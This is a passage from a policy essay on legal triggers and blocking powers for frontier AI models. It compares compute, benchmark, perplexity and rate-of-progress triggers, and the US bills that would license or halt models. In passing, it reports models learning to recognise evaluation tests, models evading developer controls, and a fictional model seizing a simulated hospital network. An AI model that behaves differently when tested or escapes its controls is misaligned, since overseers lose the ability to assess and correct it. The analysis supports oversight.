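Two bills in Congress handle changes to the threshold badly. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would have a Commerce Department official review the 10²⁶ threshold at least every two years. The official could raise it but not lower it, even if more efficient methods made smaller models dangerous. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would let the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would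 take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which the president could veto. That protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law but can leave a bad threshold in place for years. A better compromise would let the official lower the threshold immediately for a year and require Congress to approve anything longer.

### Tested capability

A capability trigger measures something closer to the danger itself, but the tests it relies on quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. Models now move through the useful range between those extremes very quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, the newsletter Understanding AI put the best score at 13.4% when the exam came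 out in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026. By November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. A legislature that had chosen 50% as a distant warning threshold in 2025 would have had to replace it within two years.

METR's test of how long a task a model can complete has a much wider range, but it is starting to have a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, so METR had to add much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the times for these longer tasks are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive, and the next generation of models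 may need tasks that last a month.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a little over four months of progress, so a trigger set at 40-hour tasks could go off about four months early or late. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

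Benchmark results may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with AI companies' internal data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so a trigger based on benchmarks could fire well before a model could do the equivalent job in a laboratory or a power company. Firing early is tolerable if the trigger only starts a review, but a ban would be hard to defend on that basis.

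Companies can also influence scores. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its result by training on cybersecurity contests, because these made up much of the small group of tasks lasting several hours. The author suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every two-to-four-hour task in the sample because Anthropic had been cautious about teaching it hacking. A company facing a restriction would want a low score and could get one by leaving the contests out of training until after the test.

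Rost's worry about models that can detect tests applies here too. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a test environment looked fake.

Capability tests are still useful, but these limits mean that a statute shouldn't name a particular benchmark. An agency should choose the tests, keep some of the tasks secret, and repeat the tests after release with the strongest tools customers can use.

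### Incidents and expected harm

An incident trigger applies after something has gone wrong, so it does not depend on a forecast. It is the best way to catch failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. However, it is difficult to define which incidents should count. California's law mostly requires an injury, so officials there received no mandatory report of the attack. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition for unauthorised access to a model's parameters and for loss of control of a model. The July intrusion would probably have qualified as a loss of control, although the bill's list of definitions does not include that term.

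The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that replies in English after a user asks for French. The definition does little harm in the bill, where a testing programme uses it to collect data, but it would be unworkable as a trigger for restrictions.

Even a well-defined incident trigger takes effect only after a failure, and the first serious failure of a very capable model might be a catastrophe. Expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, can justify action before anything has gone wrong.

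The FRONTIER Act uses expected harm in its standard for acceptable risk. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, with both weighed by probability and size, and private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would check the largest developers against that standard. Anthropic's draft bill also contains a harm test. But a developer can estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% while its critics estimate 1%, and data can't quickly settle the disagreement when the event has never happened. Expected harm is therefore a poor trigger, and is more useful for deciding how strong the response should be once something else has triggered it.

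### The rate of progress

If safety research and legislation take a fixed amount of time, faster AI progress leaves less time for both. A trigger could therefore respond to acceleration in that progress. This would also address recursive self-improvement more directly than a test of any single skill.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already includes such a trigger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

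Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic had already met this condition. She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which AI help does not increase, Cotra estimates that AI may have had to speed up their own work about tenfold to double the overall pace. She stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

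Outsiders can't determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The company had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. That is a legitimate commercial reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But the same company then sets the threshold, holds the evidence and decides whether the threshold has been met. A legislature could let the company keep doing the measurements but give an agency the unredacted evidence and the power to decide.

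The agency would still have to choose a measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures. On the fourth, a coding test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted the data best. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger would prefer the fourth measure. The law could require the agency to name several measures in advance and act when most of them cross the threshold.

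### What should follow the first alarm

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Its test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous models | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are true. The test classifies 95% of models correctly, but most alarms are false because safe models are so much more common than unsafe ones.

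A company might argue that nobody should delay a product because of an alarm that is probably wrong. Whether that's right depends on the costs. Suppose a delay costs $2 billion in lost sales and postponed benefits, a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, and the delay gives the developer time to remove 80% of the risk. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, delay pays when:

p × 80% × $100 billion > $2 billion, or p > 2.5%

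The test is well worth having even though most of its alarms are false. Before testing, the chance that a model is dangerous is 2%, so delaying every model would cost slightly more than it saved. An alarm raises that chance to 27%, and a delay then prevents about $21 billion of harm on average. A clean result lowers it to about 0.2%, and the agency should not delay the model.

A ban is harder to justify. Suppose the developer can't fix the problem, so the model must be either released or banned, and a ban would cost $40 billion in lost benefits. After one alarm, a ban would prevent only about $27 billion of harm on average, less than it would cost. If a second team then ran an equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and only two or three of the 49 safe ones. A model that failed both tests would have an 87%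 chance of being dangerous, and banning it would prevent $87 billion of harm on average.

This is the main reason a first alarm should start a short delay and a review, with a ban available later. The second test has to use different methods, because a test with the same blind spot as the first would add very little, and a model that recognised the first might well recognise the second.

Companies have similarly taken precautions without proof of danger. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections because they couldn't rule out that its knowledge of biological or other weapons made it dangerous.

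Waiting for a second result is sometimes worse than acting on the first. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy its parameters and nobody can recall it. Waiting is also worse if thieves are copying a model's parameters, or if an agent is already inside a hospital's network. In these cases, the restriction should start with the first alarm, and reviewers should then decide whether to continue it. If the restriction lapsed after 14 days unless a second test confirmed the danger, a false alarm would lead to a restriction of at most two weeks.

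Stopping a model that people already rely on is itself risky. If hospitals use it to schedule operations, a sudden halt could injure patients. While it investigates, an agency should be able to order a narrower restriction, such as cutting off the model's internet access.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity as a new measurement for triggers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

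Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 0.69 in this case, and call it log-perplexity or loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, consists mostly of lowering this number.

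OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models, measured on part of its own code. In a passage reproduced in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

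Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which training compute does not, and it doesn't depend on someone guessing the next dangerous skill, as an exam does. But as a trigger, the proposal to limit perplexity is incomplete. It specifies a measurement, a consequence and a condition for ending that consequence, but doesn't yet set a limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that the proposal also doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had crossed the limit.

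OpenAI's data also show how quickly any such limit could become outdated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the models would have taken 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the later rate, they would take about seven weeks.

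The acceleration may not last. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the jump was catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord wondered whether the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. In either case, a legislature that had set a limit in 2025 using the old trend would have been unprepared.

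Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His most important objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The evidence for this is strong. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later but differed little in pretraining. A limit set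 in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved by the end of 2025.

Kaplan worries that a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal it, or a company could use it all at once when the limit was lifted.

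Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear very weak. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Companies can also get different numbers without cheating, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 14. A model that splits the passage into 20 tokens scores 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 25 scores 0.56. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any limit. It seems developers could fix this by reporting loss per character on the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared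 dataset fairly easily.

Kaplan is right that perplexity alone would make a poor limit, but this objection is less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, which also mentions other measurements. Larsen and colleagues support the idea despite their criticisms, because a flawed standard would still slow development and companies could amend it later.

Perplexity looks more promising as a trigger for review than as a hard limit. A legislature could require developers to report their models' perplexity on a common text, and have an outside evaluator examine any model that fell below a set level. The evaluator would test the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning, so companies would gain much less by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If the level became outdated, it would cause an unnecessary review instead of an unnecessary ban.

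### Triggers that bind a legislature

Legislatures can also set triggers for themselves, usually by date. Besides sunset clauses, they can use forced votes, which require legislators to decide a question by a deadline, and review dates, which require someone to reconsider a rule. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses a sunset clause and review dates. Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year, but Congress would not have to vote on the plan.

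Past experience suggests that this omission matters, and also that a duty to vote may not be enough.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and use special powers for a year, then renew it by notifying Congress. Every six months, each chamber is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency. For more than forty years, neither chamber held such a vote. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 should have come up for consideration more than 90 times by the end of 2025.

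By then, presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the act, and over 40 were still in force. Congress had passed three resolutions to end emergencies. President Trump vetoed two in 2019, both on the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. The third ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to.

The act also has a fast-track procedure. Once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, a committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and a floor vote must follow within three more. In March 2025, House Republicans wanted to avoid a vote on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for this procedure, so the deadline never arrived.

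Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises the operation. The resolution looks much stronger than the emergencies law, because the operation is supposed to end if Congress does nothing.

Presidents have avoided starting the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. By 2017 they had sent Congress 168 reports under the resolution. Only one, about the seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the provision that starts the clock, and the fighting was over by the time the report arrived. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, President Obama's lawyers argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". That June, the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation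 and, on the same day, 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed two joint resolutions under the law to end military involvement, on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and President Trump had vetoed both.

These laws made presidents report what they were doing, and the votes forced legislators to take a public position. But neither law made Congress a regular check on the president. The president, whose own power was at stake, could decide whether the time limit had started, and Congress needed a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

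A sunset clause avoids the veto problem, but it can end rules that almost everyone wants to keep. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend American rules on protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate. The rules lapsed in July 2023, and federal inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites.

Legislators should let only some AI safety provisions expire. An official's power to stop a model is a good candidate for expiry, since renewal gives Congress a chance to examine how officials have used it. Duties to test models or report incidents should stay in force, with a review date to keep them current. If those duties could expire, an industry that disliked them would only have to block the renewal vote to end them.

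**Forced votes with a default.** Members of Congress nearly always want to protect military bases in their own districts, so Congress made closure the default. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president had approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a law rejecting the whole list. All five rounds between 1988 and 2005 took effect.

The same choice of default would matter for AI. Suppose an agency reports that AI research has begun to accelerate past an agreed threshold. If the law required Congress to vote on whether to pause larger training runs, the most likely result would be no vote and no pause. If the law instead imposed a 90-day pause that Congress could vote to lift early, the pause would stay in place unless Congress acted, and companies that objected would have a strong reason to push for a vote. The agency would need to start the pause itself,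 since a president or a developer might never do so. The law should also give the pause a fixed end, because Congress may be too divided to lift it.

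## Licences and stop orders, or who may block a model

An automatic pause works only if someone has the legal power to enforce it against a company. A legislature can grant that power in two forms. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before it trains, uses or releases a model. A stop order halts a model that could otherwise go ahead. The choice matters most when officials are slow, overloaded or unsure, because if they do nothing, a licensing law keeps the model off the market while a stop-order law allows its release.

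### Burden of proof and the cost of delay

The United States has tried both defaults for new drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She had no evidence that it caused birth defects, but she found the safety data thin and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still returning it when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale. Under the old rule, a less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. The missed-deadline rule in OpenAI's blueprint has the same default as the 1938 law.

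A licence requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, while a stop order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. Nobody can yet prove either with much confidence, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. The company has the model, the engineers and the test logs, which is a good argument for putting the burden on it. But an official who fears being blamed for a disaster can then keep asking for more tests.

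Delay also harms different people under the two powers. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year, two of them dangerous. A licensing office spends 30 days on each model and catches both dangerous ones, so it delays the 38 safe models by a total of 1,140 days. An office with stop orders delays no safe models, but it takes 20 days after release to find and halt each dangerous one, which exposes the public for a total of 40 days. Licensing is then the better system if a day of exposure does more harm than 28.5 days of delay. That much harm is unlikely from a model that gives bad tax advice, but quite plausible from one that can shut down a power grid.

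If the licensing office needed only 10 days per model, the figure would fall from 28 days to less than 10. Much of the argument over licensing is therefore about staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in a marked-up copy of OpenAI's blueprint that mandatory testing is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Under a true licence, a staff shortage would instead make oversight more restrictive, because safe models would have to wait for approval.

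Licensing was once a fairly mainstream idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models before the first AI safety summit. President Trump's June 2026 order disclaimed licensing.

### The proposals in Congress

Interest in blocking powers revived after the Hugging Face intrusion. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined such a power with a duty of care for AI companies. Some Republicans were also open to the idea. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

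By early December, members of Congress had produced five bills or drafts, one of them in two versions, and Anthropic had produced a draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three newest congressional texts.

| Proposal | Regulator | Who tests or advises | What can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The department's own testing programme | The developer's refusal to take part in testing | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
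| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence advise | An order to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department | Private evaluators with a Commerce licence | An emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
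| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Commerce Department | Private evaluators | A government power to block dangerous models | Revised text without a Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Private evaluators | Lack of approval, which every advanced model needs before release | Introduced in the Senate, December 2026 |
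| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A judge's order, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic | Circulated privately, confirmed October 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over materials such as code and model parameters on request. Developers that didn't comply could not deploy their models, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would start within 90 days of enactment. It resembles a licence, but the bill doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did terribly in the tests. The bill also has no appeal procedure of its own, which leaves companies with ordinary court review.

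Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order developers to use it. Without the first requirement, a company might be unable to carry out an order. The standard for an order is worrying because it covers a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which might mean any sufficiently capable system, including one whose safeguards work.

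*Congress moves at tech pace* traces the **FRONTIER Act** to the frontier-oversight part of the Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte and Trahan turned into a separate bill in seven weeks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925 and reports five original cosponsors.

The July text before the US Congress would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The risk would have to meet the same thresholds as in California's law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An order could be narrow, for example allowing sales only to certain customers or only with certain safeguards. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially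 on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in under five hours, so the criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, is probably the better deterrent. The emergency power takes effect on enactment, while most of the duties on large developers begin about a year later. A company can contest an order at a hearing within the Commerce Department and later in court.

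The July text also bars large developers from building or running frontier models unless they pay a fee and file a yearly statement of ownership and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays.

Trahan released a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and sets a federal floor, whereas the July text would have preempted many state rules. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

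Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing proposal of the group. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. The bill adds a requirement for approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they're right, companies already treat a supposedly voluntary review almost as a condition of release, and a statute would at least give them a written standard.

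Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

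In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said companies should be able "to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence would. Jacobs described the emergency power more narrowly, as applying to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which could have given Hugging Face a straightforward claim against OpenAI.

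None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### SAFE AI's limit on the pace of progress

The draft would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

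Suppose CAISI measured capability by the length of task a model can complete. On METR's trend, that length grows about tenfold a year. A company whose best model could handle 30-hour tasks in January would expect to reach about 300 hours a year later. If the bound were fourfold growth a year, it could reach only 120 hours.

A developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. If a new model proved able in July to complete 200-hour tasks, the company would have to withhold it for about ten months, until the limit rose to that level. A limit on training compute would avoid such surprises but would not account for improvements in training methods. CAISI would probably need both kinds, with the compute limit as the everyday rule and the capability limit as a check on whether it was working. Since companies would specify the limits, CAISI would also need the power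 to reject any that were too generous.

Most of SAFE AI's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028. Some forecasters think recursive self-improvement could arrive by the summer of 2027. In that case, the power designed to slow it would take effect more than a year late, and until then the Secretary would have to argue that fast progress was itself an emergency.

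The wait is understandable because CAISI would need to write standards, consult on them and, on its small budget, hire people to apply them. But not every provision depends on that work. For example, a company could start reporting within weeks how much of its research runs without human review. Congress could bring such duties forward and keep the longer wait for standards that need new tests.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

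In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or running a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had been making since June.

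Anthropic's draft bill uses the same numbers as the July FRONTIER Act, but its list of dangers is shorter and omits chemical and nuclear weapons. The bills differ more in who can halt a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would leave that decision to a judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act alone.

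Anthropic's draft bill disappointed many safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A statute can have this effect if it creates one route for blocking models and closes the others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* observed that the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

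This is a fair worry, but it also applies to the July FRONTIER Act. That bill makes its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from improvised threats, but if the Commerce Secretary is unwilling to act, nobody else in the federal government can act on that ground.

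In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training, whereas the October draft had covered release and use. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks called the new plan "regulatory capture".

Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, to give people time to examine the stronger model first. The wait would apply even if nobody had found a problem, so it is neither a licence nor a stop order. A rule that covered only public releases would miss this internal use.

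The wait might not slow companies very much. If a developer makes a big jump every 180 days, stopping all useful work during the wait would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days. Researchers would keep working with the older model, so the actual delay would be shorter. The proposal's weak point is the phrase "much stronger", because a company could avoid the wait by splitting a big improvement into several small ones. Comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait would mostly prevent this.

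### A failed test a week before release

Tamarack, a fictional developer, plans to release a model on Monday 14 June 2027. On 7 June, an outside evaluator finds that the model took over a simulated hospital network in four of ten attempts with its safeguards on. This example assumes that each of three proposals is fully in force.

Under the MONITOR Act, the model needs approval, and it is denied approval because it failed the test. No official has to issue an order or prove anything by 14 June. Tamarack has a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly, and it will probably test earlier next time.

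Under the July FRONTIER Act, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator thinks the danger is imminent. If it thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, it records a deficiency, and Tamarack has 14 days to describe its planned fixes. Tamarack can release the model in the meantime.

If the evaluator thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by 10 June. On 11 June, the Secretary decides there is no time for advance notice and issues a provisional order stopping the release. Tamarack asks for a hearing on 14 June, and the Secretary has until 14 July to rule. The provisional order would lapse a week after the ruling, so the Secretary confirms the finding and issues a final order on 15 July, which lasts until 13 October. Tamarack can't challenge the order itself in court until the final order is issued, 34 days after the provisional order took effect.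 If Tamarack fixes the flaw in August, it can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

**Under Anthropic's draft,** the evaluator also has 72 hours to report. If it reports on 10 June, the government has four days to persuade a judge. Tamarack's lawyers argue that real hospitals have security teams, which the simulation lacked, and that nobody is known to be planning an attack, so the harm isn't imminent. A judge might block the release temporarily while considering the evidence, but otherwise Tamarack can go ahead.

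If a second evaluator discovers in July that the simulated network was badly configured and the model is harmless, Tamarack will have lost about a month of sales under the first two schemes and perhaps nothing under the third. If the evaluator instead confirms the danger, the first two schemes will have protected the hospitals, and the third may have left the model in public use for weeks.

### Safeguards against abuse

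An official could misuse these powers to punish a critic or to help a favoured rival get to market first. The published text of the July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards against this, but some are weaker than they look.

The numbers in the bill's written standard limit officials' discretion, because an official can't plausibly claim that a rude chatbot will kill 50 people. The word "imminent" limits it much less. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain harms. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. That would cover many frontier models. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that the harm itself is likely within a stated period, such as six months.

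The exclusivity clause covers only actions taken wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a hostile official could avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as a problem with a government contract.

The Secretary must set out the facts and main reasons for a final order in writing. If the department has published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary must also apply them. But if the department never publishes methods, the Secretary doesn't have to produce a technical assessment. The statute should require the department to publish them by a fixed date.

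A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. Renewal is reasonable for a model that stays dangerous, but after the second or third, the government should probably have to convince a judge.

The bill is weakest on fast court review. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the company may never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. A company could lose its lead over a rival during a 45-day delay. The hearing officer is no substitute for a judge, because the Secretary who issued the order can choose that officer.

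Aviation law shows that faster review is possible. When the FAA uses its emergency powers to ground an airline, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days. A court could review an order blocking an AI model on a similar timetable, with the order staying in force while the judge reads the evidence.

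Licence denials also need quick review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system partly because the censor could block a film without having to justify the decision promptly in court. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is protected speech, but a company denied a licence under the MONITOR Act would very likely argue that it is, so it would be wise to build a prompt hearing into the bill.

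The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days, along with the reasons and any technical assessment. The department must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might first hear of a provisional order from the company or a committee. Congress can hold a hearing, but it can cancel the order only by passing a law. Notifying Congress therefore helps expose a pattern of abuse but does little for the first company affected.

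These safeguards all guard against a Secretary who does too much. The July bill does little about the opposite case, in which an evaluator reports an imminent danger and a Secretary friendly to the company ignores it. It would help to require the Secretary to answer every such report in writing within a week and send the answer to the same committees.

### Too weak or too broad

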